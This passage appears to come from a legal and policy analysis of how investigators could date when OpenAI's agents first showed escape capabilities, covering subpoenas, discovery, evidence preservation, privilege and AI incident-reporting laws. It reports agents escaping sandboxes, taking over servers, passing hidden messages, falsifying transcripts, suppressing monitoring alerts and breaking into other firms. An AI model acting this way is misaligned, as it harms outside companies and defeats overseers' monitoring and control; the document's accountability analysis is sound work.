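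Alabama's subpoena does not mention weights or checkpoints, but the state can argue that it covers them. Alabama asks for "all materials" about the unreleased model and takes its definition of a document from Federal Rule of Evidence 1001, under which a "writing" can consist of numbers set down in any form, as a file of weights does. But the instructions call for page images on a CD, DVD or external hard drive, with a number stamped on every page. A model with a trillion weights, printed at 1,000 to a page, would fill a billion pages, and nobody could run the model from those images. For proprietary databases, Alabama asks OpenAI to preserve "functionality", which is closer to what a tester needs.

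Even a complete copy of the unreleased model might not establish when the capability was present. An investigator needs the earlier checkpoints and the older models that stopped trying at the same obstacle, along with the harness, instructions and computing budget used in each test. The states also don't clearly ask for alerts that staff closed as false alarms, OpenAI's deletion schedules, or the terms it used to search its old logs. A preservation letter for the next incident should name all of these and ask the developer to keep the checkpoints runnable.

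### What has happened since

Two days after Alabama's deadline, the state's chief counsel, Katherine Robertson, said in an interview that her office "certainly hadn't received everything that we sought" (Knowles, 2026, *Katherine Robertson*). Robertson was also the Republican nominee for attorney general, so she had a political reason to sound tough. Partial production by the first deadline is common and doesn't prove obstruction.

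Other authorities followed. The California Attorney General's Office announced a subpoena of OpenAI at the end of September (*Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the FTC had demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic. Each demand runs to more than 50 pages and covers security incidents, safeguards and marketing materials, according to Bot Mutiny's summary, *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). The marketing materials could reveal dates the companies gave customers. On November 2, Baker (2026) reported in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* that Delaware had also subpoenaed OpenAI, whose restructuring as a for-profit company the state had approved a year earlier.

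California was dissatisfied with what its subpoenas had produced and sued two weeks later. In the complaint, the California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI may have counted these incidents using a broad definition of losing control. The earliest could predate anything OpenAI has published. OpenAI replied that it has published detailed technical and independent reports (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

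Some evidence is now outside OpenAI's control. By September 30, it had sent notices to 100 third parties about misaligned activity by its models, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. An investigator can ask the recipients for the notices and their own server logs. If one recipient's logs show such activity in March, the earliest known record dates from March at the latest, even if OpenAI's own records start later.

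### Witnesses and expert access

Once somebody sues, discovery lets both sides demand documents from each other, question witnesses under oath and inspect physical or electronic evidence. The federal rules described here would apply if the FTC or an injured company sued in federal court. California filed in its own state court, whose rules set out similar procedures in different words.

Federal Rule 30 normally allows each side ten depositions of up to seven hours each. Under Rule 30(b)(6), a claimant can also give a company a list of topics and require it to send someone prepared to answer on its behalf. A good topic would be when any employee first learned that agents were using the package server to exchange messages. The representative can't answer "I don't know" if the company could reasonably find out.

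The investigator should also question the people who were there, which for the June 27 alert means the responders who found the message board and the on-call staff who advised that the evaluation could continue. It is best to get the documents before questioning them. The GM switch engineer's denial under oath would have been hard to challenge without the x-rays.

Former employees can be useful witnesses. Duball cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI fired three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with outside evaluators. One of them had been OpenAI's contact with METR and Redwood Research during the review. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information and broken its policies. A confidentiality agreement doesn't excuse anyone from testifying under a valid subpoena, though a judge may keep parts of the testimony private.

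Experts have to run the old models to establish a date of presence. Rule 34 lets a party "inspect, copy, test, or sample" electronic information, which is broad enough to cover a checkpoint. A judge would probably refuse to let a claimant take the weights away, because a thief could do great damage with them. Experts could work on the developer's own machines under agreed conditions, as they do in software cases, where they often read source code on a computer with no internet connection.

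The copyright lawsuits against OpenAI show a risk of this arrangement. In November 2024, the New York Times told the court that OpenAI engineers had erased search results its experts had stored on a machine OpenAI provided. The newspaper's lawyers saw no reason to think this was deliberate, and OpenAI blamed a configuration change that the plaintiffs had requested. Even so, experts testing a developer's checkpoints should insist on keeping copies of their results elsewhere.

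### How much a judge will order

Rule 26(b)(1) allows discovery of material that isn't privileged, is relevant to a claim or defence, and is proportional to the needs of the case. To assess proportionality, the judge weighs the importance of the issues, the money at stake, each side's resources and access to the information, how much the material would help, and whether the burden outweighs the benefit. Outsiders can argue that they need discovery because OpenAI has nearly all the evidence, while OpenAI can argue that searching millions of runs and billions of log entries is too burdensome.

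Relevance depends on the claim. In a negligence case over the July break-in, transcripts of agents escaping in May are plainly relevant to what OpenAI should have foreseen. The relevance of old checkpoints is harder to establish, because OpenAI could argue that negligence depends on what it knew, so what an untested model could have done doesn't matter. The claimant's best answer is that a careful developer would have tested the checkpoint, and that running it now would show what the test would have found.

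Sampling can reduce the burden. If one transcript in 10,000 shows an escape, a random sample of 30,000 has about a 95% chance of including at least one. Drawing a separate sample of that size for each of the 12 weeks from April 20 to July 13 would take 360,000 transcripts. These samples would show roughly when the behaviour became this common, but would probably miss the first instance. In the copyright litigation, a judge ordered OpenAI to produce a much larger sample, 20 million of the tens of billions of ChatGPT conversations it had stored, with identifying details removed.

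### When the duty to preserve begins, and what happens if records are lost

American companies may delete most old records until they have a duty to keep them. In federal court, that duty begins when a company reasonably anticipates litigation, which can be well before anyone sends a letter. For OpenAI, the latest plausible start date is August 3. July 20 is more likely, because the company learned that day that its own models had broken into another business. A claimant could argue for July 5, when OpenAI found that agents had taken over an internal server, but no outsider was yet known to have been harmed.

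If a developer automatically deletes server logs after 90 days, a log from April 20 would disappear on July 19, one day before the more likely start of the duty to preserve records. A log from May 26 would last until August 24, so the developer would have to save it. With a 30-day schedule, the May log would be gone by June 25. OpenAI's April record evidently survived, because the company published it, but other records from the spring may not have.

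Rule 37(e) governs electronic information that a party loses after the duty begins. A judge has to work through these conditions:

1. The party should have preserved the information because it anticipated a lawsuit or was already in one.
2. It lost the information because it failed to take reasonable steps.
3. Nobody can restore or replace the information through further discovery.
4. If the loss harms the other side, the judge may order measures no greater than necessary to cure the harm.
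5. If the party intended to deprive the other side of the information, the judge may presume that it was unfavourable, tell the jury that it may or must do so, or decide the case against that party.

The invented developer's February 3 checkpoint could escape its sandbox. When an agent damaged another firm's systems on July 1, the developer should have switched off automatic deletion. If it forgot, and a clean-up program deleted the checkpoint in August, retraining wouldn't reliably reproduce the weights, though a neighbouring checkpoint might partly substitute. Even without proof of intent, a judge could forbid the developer to argue that the February checkpoint lacked the capability, and the jury could presume that the checkpoint had it if intent were proved.

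Even gross carelessness isn't enough for that presumption, but repeated deletion can persuade a judge that the loss was intentional. In the antitrust litigation over Google's app store, the company let employees' chats be automatically deleted after 24 hours while it had a duty to preserve them. The judge found in 2023 that Google had intended to keep evidence from its opponents, and told the jury in Epic Games' case that it could infer the missing chats were unfavourable to Google. Staff chats are often the best evidence of when a developer knew about a capability, so a preservation letter should name the chat system.

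California's state courts also protect routine deletion done in good faith. A state appeals court held in *Victor Valley Union High School District v. Superior Court* (2023) that the protection ends once litigation is reasonably foreseeable, meaning probable or likely.

Records can also be missing for reasons other than deletion. Boone reports California's allegation, based on OpenAI's disclosure in October, that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If this happened during the period in question, the absence of an alert is weak evidence that nothing occurred, even if nobody at the company did anything wrong.

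### Evidence of later safety measures

After an incident, a developer usually improves its safeguards, and a claimant will want to use the improvements as proof that the developer should have done better. Federal Rule of Evidence 407 bars evidence of later measures that would have made the harm less likely if it is offered to prove negligence, culpable conduct, a product defect or the need for a warning. The rule is meant to let companies make repairs without worrying that the repairs will be used against them.

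Despite this rule, a judge may admit the evidence to contradict a witness or to prove that a precaution was feasible, if the developer disputes that. For example, a claimant couldn't use OpenAI's new monitoring system to show that the company had been careless in July, but could use it to contradict an OpenAI witness who testified that such monitoring was impossible then.

The rule covers only measures taken after the harm. OpenAI repaired the known flaw in its package server in early July, before agents broke into Hugging Face. In a case about Hugging Face's losses, the rule therefore does not cover that repair, which is good evidence of what OpenAI knew by then.

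Rule 407 restricts what a jury may hear, but it doesn't stop an investigator from obtaining the documents. Several federal appeals courts have also held that a report analysing an accident is not a remedial measure, so its findings can be admissible even if its recommendations are not. The Ninth Circuit was more protective in *Maddox v. City of Los Angeles* (1986), where it treated an internal disciplinary investigation as a remedial measure.

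### Investigations run by lawyers

A company can keep some of its own investigation private by having lawyers direct it. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to get or give legal advice. Rule 26(b)(3), the work-product rule, protects documents prepared because of expected litigation. Opponents can sometimes obtain factual work product if they have a substantial need for it and can't get the equivalent elsewhere without undue hardship.

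Neither protection covers the underlying facts. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court held that employees' answers to a company lawyer's questions were privileged, but the government could still question the employees itself. An investigator may ask an OpenAI engineer "When did you first see the message board?" but not "What did you tell the company's lawyer about it?" Attaching the ticket the engineer wrote in June to a later email to a lawyer doesn't make the ticket privileged.

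Companies that suffer data breaches have tested how far the protection extends to outside experts. These rulings went against them:

| Case | Who investigated | Why the judge ordered disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| *Capital One* (Virginia, 2020) | Mandiant, a security firm that the bank already had on retainer | The new contract through the bank's lawyers covered essentially the same work, and the bank shared the report with about 50 employees, four regulators and an accountant |
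| *Clark Hill* (Washington, D.C., 2021) | Duff & Phelps, hired by the hacked law firm's outside lawyers | The firm had no comparable business report, and it used this one for recommendations and shared it with IT staff and the FBI |
| *Rutter's* (Pennsylvania, 2021) | Kroll, hired by lawyers for a chain of convenience stores | The purpose was to find out whether a breach had happened, and the company's witness knew of nobody who was expecting a lawsuit |

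In each case, the judge asked whether the company would have needed much the same investigation even if there had been no lawsuit. In 2023, a court in Washington state likewise ordered the brewpub chain McMenamins to hand over a report on a ransomware attack.

Other companies have successfully claimed privilege. Target ran two investigations after its 2013 breach, one for ordinary business purposes and another to inform its lawyers, and in 2015 a judge largely protected the second. In *In re FirstEnergy Corp.* (2025), the Sixth Circuit protected law firms' investigations into a bribery scandal at an energy company. It reasoned that the company had sought legal advice, and that the privilege survived even though the company also used the advice for business decisions.

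OpenAI's August report mentions outside experts retained to assist counsel. A judge would ask what they were hired to do, and whether OpenAI's engineers would have needed the same analysis anyway. IT之家's *美国阿拉巴马州向OpenAI发出传票，就其模型入侵Hugging Face事件展开调查* (2026), a Chinese news report on the Alabama subpoena, reports that OpenAI said it would give a technical report to the authorities and publish its findings. Those are purposes other than litigation, which helps a claimant. OpenAI could answer that, like Target, it had a technical investigation for the public and separate expert work for its lawyers.

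A company that publishes a report doesn't necessarily have to disclose the work behind it. GM published Anton Valukas's report on the ignition switch, but in 2015 a federal judge in New York let the company withhold his team's notes and summaries of witness interviews. The claimants had the documents cited in the report and could question the witnesses. OpenAI's critics would therefore have a weak claim to its lawyers' interview notes as long as the staff and original logs remain available. Their claim to the experts' factual results would be stronger if OpenAI had since lost the logs or only those experts had been able to run the restricted model.

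The list of withheld documents can be useful even if the investigator never sees the documents themselves. Alabama requires a privilege log giving each document's date, author, recipients and general subject. If the log showed that an engineer wrote to a company lawyer about "agent messages" on June 29, the investigator would have strong evidence that the engineer knew about them by that day.

### How privilege changes what people write down

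Lawyers who fear disclosure may advise investigators to write less. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), by Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods, draws on more than 60 interviews with people involved in responding to breaches, including lawyers, forensic investigators and insurers. It reports that lawyers often told forensic firms not to recommend improvements, restricted their direct contact with the client, and limited who inside the company could see the findings. Lawyers also often refused to share written findings with insurers and other outsiders, and some investigations produced no written report.

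Without the report, an investigator can still reconstruct the date of first record from surviving logs, but the date of knowledge may depend on somebody's memory of a phone call. The rulings against Capital One, Clark Hill and Rutter's may have made this problem worse, because a lawyer who can no longer count on keeping a report private has more reason not to commission one.

The study's interviews can establish that a practice exists and explain it, but they can't measure how common it is or show what companies would have written without privilege. Data breaches also differ from AI incidents, because an AI developer needs its engineers to understand an escape before it can safely train the next model. That need should lead to some written analysis, even if the lawyers would prefer none.

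There is a good case for keeping some protection because, as the Supreme Court reasoned in *Upjohn*, lawyers can't advise a company properly unless employees tell them the truth. An engineer who closed the wrong alert might speak candidly to a company lawyer but say nothing if the conversation would be disclosed to a claimant. A company that expects every finding to become evidence against it also has less reason to look, as with the costly searches of old transcripts. Privilege doesn't rule out disclosure, since OpenAI and Anthropic both published damaging findings while they could have kept much of their lawyers' work private.

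Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods propose protecting breach investigations whether or not lawyers run them, while requiring companies to disclose specific forensic evidence and analysis. American hospitals have a partial model in the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, which protects certain analyses of medical errors but not the patient's original records. A similar rule for AI would protect an engineer's frank opinion about a missed alert, but investigators could still obtain the alert, the transcript and their dates. This looks better than the present system, in which protection depends on who signed the expert's contract.

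### Where this step fails

Routine deletion before the duty to preserve records begins is the hardest problem, because no court can punish it afterwards and the missing records may be the earliest. Alabama's instruction to account for destroyed documents helps a little. If OpenAI says when, how and why it deleted each document, an investigator can at least distinguish periods with no incidents from periods with no records. But a company that deletes millions of files automatically may have no list of what they contained.

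Investigators can also have too much to read. At ten minutes each, a million transcripts would take about 167,000 hours, or more than 80 people working full time for a year. Investigators will have to use AI to search them, as OpenAI, Anthropic and METR did, and the search may miss things. They should agree on the method with the developer beforehand and test it on transcripts with known incidents. Otherwise, the developer can dispute any date the search produces.

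Protecting trade secrets is a legitimate reason to limit discovery, since weights and training methods are worth billions of dollars. Under Rule 26(c), a judge can restrict who sees them without blocking access. Usually the claimant's experts learn the date but the public doesn't. Documents that companies give the FTC under a civil investigative demand are also exempt from public-records requests, so even a successful federal investigation may give outsiders no evidence to check.

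Most lawsuits settle before trial, often confidentially. GM settled confidentially with Brooke Melton's parents in September 2013, about five months before its first recall. Florida, one of the 15 states that wrote to OpenAI, has a law against court orders that conceal public hazards, but many states have no equivalent. A public authority can bargain for more disclosure, as prosecutors did in 2015 when they made GM admit the statement of facts that supplied many of the dates in that case.

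## Records and reports the law already requires

An investigator's job is much easier if the law required the developer to keep dated records before the incident. Three laws on the largest general-purpose models require this to some extent: the European Union's AI Act, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (usually called SB 53) and New York's RAISE Act. Illinois has enacted a similar law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

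| | EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| What the developer must write | Technical documentation, a model report before release, incident reports | A safety framework, a report with each release, summaries of internal-use risk, incident reports | Much the same as in California |
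| How long it must keep this | 10 years after release for descriptions of evaluations, 5 years for incident records | 5 years, but only for text it redacted from published documents | Apparently no general duty to keep test records |
| Who receives it | The European Commission's AI Office | The Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
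| What starts the incident clock | Awareness that its model was involved | Discovery of the incident | Determining that an incident occurred |
| Time allowed | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours |

None of these laws expressly requires a developer to keep transcripts, server logs or checkpoints. They mostly produce descriptions of the evidence, which can help prove what a developer knew but are much less useful for finding out when a model first had a capability.

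### What the EU makes developers document

The AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models cover those with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must evaluate such a model, document its attempts to make the model misbehave, and report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Code of Practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic both signed in 2025, makes these duties specific. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show that it complies in some other way.

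A signatory sends the AI Office a model report when it releases a model in the EU. The report includes evaluation results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and it should, because five will rarely contain anything unusual. If agents falsified parts of 7% of their transcripts, as METR found in those it evaluated at OpenAI, five random transcripts would have about a 30% chance of including a falsified one (1 − 0.93⁵). If an agent escapes in one run out of 10,000, the chance of seeing an escape in five transcripts is about 0.05%.

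The Code also requires the developer to define its danger levels in advance. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes the measure, which says the levels must be measurable, be based on what the model can do, and include at least one that the model has not reached. An investigator can use these levels as a definition fixed before the incident. If a spring model report puts the model below the level for autonomous hacking, the developer has also made a dated claim that the model lacked that capability, and someone can test that claim on the old weights.

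The main gap is models that a developer never sells. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so a research prototype like the one that drove the Hugging Face break-in may never need a model report.

### What California makes developers document

SB 53 covers both released and unreleased models. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier model" as a broadly trained, general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework that includes the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities. With each release, it must also publish summaries of its "catastrophic risk" assessments and their results. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than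 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve weapons of mass destruction, an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime, or a model evading control.

The most useful documents for dating a capability are probably the confidential ones about internal use. A large developer must send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models, every three months unless it specifies another reasonable schedule. If OpenAI reports by calendar quarter, it would have been preparing a summary around the end of June 2026, a month after an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and within days of the June 27 alert. If that summary mentions the messages, it shows that its writers knew about them before the break-in. If it doesn't, an investigator can ask whether anyone told the writers.

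These summaries may contain very little. The law doesn't specify how thorough an assessment must be, and nobody routinely checks the assessments. The advocacy group ARI objected in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that SB 53 has "no systematic way to verify compliance" and depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. An earlier draft of the bill would have required annual outside audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

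SB 53 sets only one retention period, which requires a developer that redacts a published document to keep the unredacted text for five years. The rule doesn't cover the test results behind the document or anything the developer never published.

### New York's lost duty to keep repeatable tests

The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have been more useful. Before releasing a model, a large developer would have had to record its tests and results in enough detail for others to repeat the testing procedure, and keep that record while the model was in use and for five years afterward. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to amend it. The amendments, enacted in early 2026, replaced most of the text with language modelled on SB 53 and appear to have removed the requirement to keep test records in that detail.

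Its loss matters most when a developer says its model failed a test for a capability. Suppose the invented developer reports that its February model "did not reach the threshold" for escaping a sandbox. A repeatable record might show that testers made 20 ten-minute attempts with a basic harness. An investigator could then run the same test on a later model known to escape. If that model also fails, the test was too weak to show that the February model lacked the capability. No one could run this check from the developer's summary alone.

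Even the original duty would have left gaps. It covered test procedures and results but not the old weights, which an investigator would have needed to repeat a test on the same model. It also applied only to models a developer was about to deploy, so it would not have covered a prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

### Would OpenAI have had to report?

California's definition of a "critical safety incident" has four parts:

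1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or removes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer in order to subvert its controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

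The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody and did far less than $1 billion of damage, so only the law's provision on deception could apply. At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of Cal OES said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* attributes this to the law's exclusion of the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. But the exclusion applies only to evaluations meant to elicit deception, and ExploitGym was meant to measure hacking.

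Cal OES may still be right, though a judge could reasonably decide either way. OpenAI would have had to report if the agents' falsified transcripts were deception aimed at its monitoring and that deception demonstrated a materially higher risk of a catastrophe. OpenAI would answer that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors ultimately see. A prosecutor could reply that the law covers using deception to subvert monitoring, whether or not it works, and that the same agents had just taken over a server and broken into another company.

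California alleges that agents used inside OpenAI were able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. This is a stronger candidate for mandatory reporting. If the agents did this by deceiving OpenAI during ordinary work, the exclusion for evaluations doesn't apply, and only the level of risk is open to dispute. The reports are confidential, so outsiders can't learn from the state's files whether OpenAI reported it.

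The EU Code would probably have required a report on the Hugging Face break-in. It gives a signatory five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes cyberattacks, after learning that its model was involved. The other deadlines are two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment. OpenAI connected its models with the intrusion on July 20, so its report to the AI Office would have been due by July 25. The company could argue that the research prototype was exempt. That argument is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, if it was already on the EU market. Either way, the Commission couldn't fine anyone under these rules until August 2.

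The following table applies each rule to the break-in, using July 20 as the date of knowledge:

| Rule | Reportable? | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Probably, if a model on the EU market was involved | July 25 | AI Office |
| SB 53 | No, according to Cal OES | August 4, if it had been | Cal OES |
| RAISE as amended, had it been in force | Probably not | July 23, if it had been | Department of Financial Services |
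| RAISE as first passed, had it been in force | Arguably, as a critical failure of the developer's controls | July 23 | State authorities |

The original RAISE bill would have mattered more for the earlier events. It covered failures of control that were evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if they harmed nobody. Its 72-hour reporting deadline also ran from when a developer learned facts that supported a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred. OpenAI found on July 5 that agents had taken over an internal server. If that counted, a report would have been due on July 8, three days before the intrusion at Hugging Face. California state senator Scott Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047, the stricter bill he wrote and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the incident.

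Another incident could test the EU rules more directly. Mission Local cites a Reuters report from early September tying OpenAI to a previously undisclosed incident in May, in which autonomous agents hijacked a German website. If that is right, agents were attacking outsiders well before they reached Modal's customer on July 9. If OpenAI knew at the time, the five-day reporting deadline may have passed in spring, but if it learned of the incident only from a later search of its logs, a report in August could have been on time.

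Anthropic had identified three of its incidents by July 24, so a report under the EU Code would have been due by July 29 if they were serious enough and involved models on the EU market. The models included Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, but also an internal research model, according to IST. The January incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which strengthens the argument that the incident was exempt as pre-release testing. Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover Anthropic's incidents either.

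### Why a clock that starts on discovery favours a late date

Because the developer supplies the date on which it discovered a problem, giving a later date may also make a late report appear to be on time. Suppose that in the invented case escapes must be reported within 15 days of discovery and the developer reports on June 28. If it discovered the problem on June 15, when the researcher understood the March transcript, the report was due on June 30 and is two days early. If the alert of April 2 counts as discovery, the report was due on April 17 and is 72 days late.

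California's reporting form does little to expose this. Under the section of the code that Counsel Stack reproduces, the form must include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. The section doesn't require the date of discovery, so Cal OES may be unable to tell whether a report is on time. A developer that later learns more "may" file an amended report but doesn't have to. A company whose earliest known incident moved from April to January, as Anthropic's did, could leave April in the state's files.

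There is still a good reason to count the deadline from discovery. If it ran from the incident itself, Anthropic's look-back search would have found a January event whose deadline had passed months earlier. Every successful search would then expose a violation, which would give developers more reason not to look.

The US penalties are also small compared with what a developer can save by concealing an early date. Under SB 53, a large developer that fails to report faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. The amended RAISE Act allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. If admitting an early date would cost a developer $100 million in damages, an extra $1 million penalty for concealing it would deter the developer only if it thought the chance of discovery was at least about 99%. The EU can fine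 a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, which is a much stronger deterrent for a large company.

According to Hochul's announcement of the RAISE agreement, the 72-hour reporting period starts when a developer determines that an incident occurred. A company can postpone that determination, as General Motors did when it kept delaying its committee's decision on the ignition switch. An investigator using the New York law should check whether the codified wording mentions a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, because the facts supporting such a belief can be in a ticket nobody has read.

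### Rules that count what a careful firm would have known

Other American laws make delay less rewarding by starting the reporting period when an organization should have known about a problem, even if it didn't. Under the federal rules on breaches of health records, a hospital or insurer is treated as discovering a breach on the first day it knows of it, or would have known with reasonable diligence. Any employee's knowledge counts, except that of the person who committed the breach. Under a rule like this, OpenAI couldn't rely on the fact that some of its leaders hadn't understood the agents' messages in early July. If the internal team understood in late May what it was seeing, the reporting period would have started then.

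The Consumer Product Safety Commission's rules address in more detail information that is slow to reach a company's executives. A firm must report within 24 hours of obtaining information that suggests a dangerous defect. The Commission assumes that such information reaches the responsible executive within five working days of reaching an employee who could be expected to appreciate its significance. The firm may normally take another ten working days to investigate. The Commission also treats the firm as knowing what it would have learned by checking complaints with due care. Under these rules, the engineer's misreading of the April alert would delay the invented developer's reporting deadline only if a competent engineer might reasonably have made the same mistake.

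Car-safety law requires a carmaker to report a safety defect within five working days, the deadline GM missed over the ignition switch. The five days normally start when the carmaker determines that the defect exists, but a federal court held in a 1983 case against GM that the duty to report also arises when the company should have determined this. The report must include a chronology of the main events that led to the determination, with a summary of warranty claims, field reports and other information and the dates the company received them.

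The chronology doesn't have to include the day the carmaker first knew of the defect, so it only partly addresses Wowak's complaint that regulators don't collect that date. But it gives the regulator a list of dated documents to check. GM's filings in February 2014 traced its ignition switch problem to 2004. In March, the company filed a revised chronology that went back to 2001, when engineers found a problem with the switch while developing the Saturn Ion. Two months later, GM agreed to pay a $35 million penalty for reporting the defect too late.

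The closest equivalent in AI law is in the EU Code, which is better on this point than SB 53. An incident report under the Code must give the incident's start and end dates, the chain of events that led to it, an analysis of its causes, and any related patterns the developer found while monitoring the model, such as near misses. The developer must update the AI Office at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and submit a final report within 60 days of its resolution. For the Hugging Face break-in, an honest account of the chain of events would presumably have included the outside access on May 26 and the server takeover on June 26. OpenAI mentioned neither in its July 21 notice.

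If California wanted a similar chronology, it could ask for four dates with each report: when the earliest related record was created, when somebody first opened it, when somebody first understood it, and when the company decided it had to report. A developer could still get these dates wrong, but an investigator could check them against the developer's access logs and tickets.

### The case for narrow definitions

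Cal OES told Mission Local that SB 53 is not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. An agency that receives too many reports may overlook the important ones. AI agents often misbehave in tests, and IST notes that the UK AI Security Institute recorded 17 unsanctioned actions by models from Anthropic and OpenAI during its cybersecurity testing. If the law required a full report on each of these, and on each of the more than 80 losses of control that California alleges at OpenAI, developers would spend time describing harmless failures, and the state might not have enough experts to read the reports.

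Developers also have reasonable objections to reporting early. An early report on an escape may describe an unpatched software flaw, and a leak from the agency would help attackers. Testers try to make models deceive them, so a law without an exclusion for evaluations would penalise the companies that test most rigorously. The paperwork would burden smaller developers more, which is one reason the California legislature limited the law to the largest models.

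Lobbying influenced the definition as well. *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* notes that under late amendments, stolen weights and loss of control count only if they result in death or bodily injury. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that tech industry lobbying weakened the bill. Before those amendments, a loss of control that injured nobody might have been reportable.

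The narrow definition makes it much harder to date a capability. The government receives its first report only after people have been hurt or a model has shown that a catastrophe is more likely. Earlier, harmless escapes are the best evidence of when the capability first appeared, but no outside body has a dated record of them. Avoiding a flood of paperwork is a good reason not to require a full report on every escape. But developers already send the state quarterly summaries of internal-use risk, and adding a line for each escape would take little work.

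OpenAI came to favour a broader law. *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) reported in August that the company wanted SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards". *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) points out that OpenAI had opposed the law. OpenAI made the request after the break-in, and the changes would apply to its competitors too, so it gave up less than it might seem. The request still undermines the claim that wider reporting is impractical.

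### Who may see the reports, and what developers may tell the public

SB 53 exempts incident reports, internal-use summaries and staff reports from California's public-records law, so an injured company can't use that law to get them from the state. The state may pass incident and staff reports to legislators, the governor, other agencies and the federal government, but even those copies may omit companies' trade secrets (CalMatters, 2025). From 2027, Cal OES must publish an annual summary of incidents, but only in anonymised and aggregated form. The summary could show that developers reported three incidents in a year without giving the date of any of them.

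An exemption from public-records law doesn't by itself stop a court from ordering a developer to produce its own copy of the exempt record. A claimant should therefore ask the company for everything it sent to Cal OES or the AI Office, including drafts.

Public statements are easier to check. SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a developer's frontier models or about how it manages that risk. It also bars large developers from misleading anyone about whether they follow their own frameworks. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, so it matters both what the developer knew and what it should have known, as it does under California's false-advertising statute. The ban may not cover a misleading account of an ordinary break-in, because that account may not be about catastrophic risk.

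In February 2026, the watchdog group Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken California's SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without following its own safety framework. Fortune (2026) quotes the group's founder calling the alleged violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". The state Attorney General's office would not comment on any investigation. Such disputes can help date a capability, because a framework's duties often begin when the developer classifies a model as dangerous, and someone at the company has to record that decision.

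### Staff who report problems

SB 53 forbids developers from punishing or silencing "covered employees" who report a substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law, to the authorities or to certain people within the company. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The responders who found the agents' message board on June 27 might qualify, but a researcher who noticed odd messages while doing other work might not. California's general whistleblower law still protects any employee who reports a violation. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) criticises late amendments for narrowing who is eligible.

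Protection also depends on who receives the disclosure. SB 53 protects disclosures to the Attorney General, federal authorities, managers and colleagues with the power to investigate, but not to outside evaluators, the alleged recipients in the case of the three safety employees OpenAI fired. The law gives evaluators themselves no protection from retaliation, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. The EU's whistleblower directive, which has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, also covers contractors and suppliers. New York's RAISE Act appears to add no whistleblower protection.

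A less noticed provision could be very useful for establishing when a developer knew about a danger. A large developer must have an internal channel for reporting these concerns anonymously, update the person who reported every month, and share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. It doesn't have to share a report with an officer or director accused of wrongdoing in it. If an employee used the channel in May, the law would have required the company to inform its leaders by August at the latest, and there should be a dated document proving that it did. This could help a claimant seeking punitive damages, which depend on what senior managers knew.

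### What could change these rules

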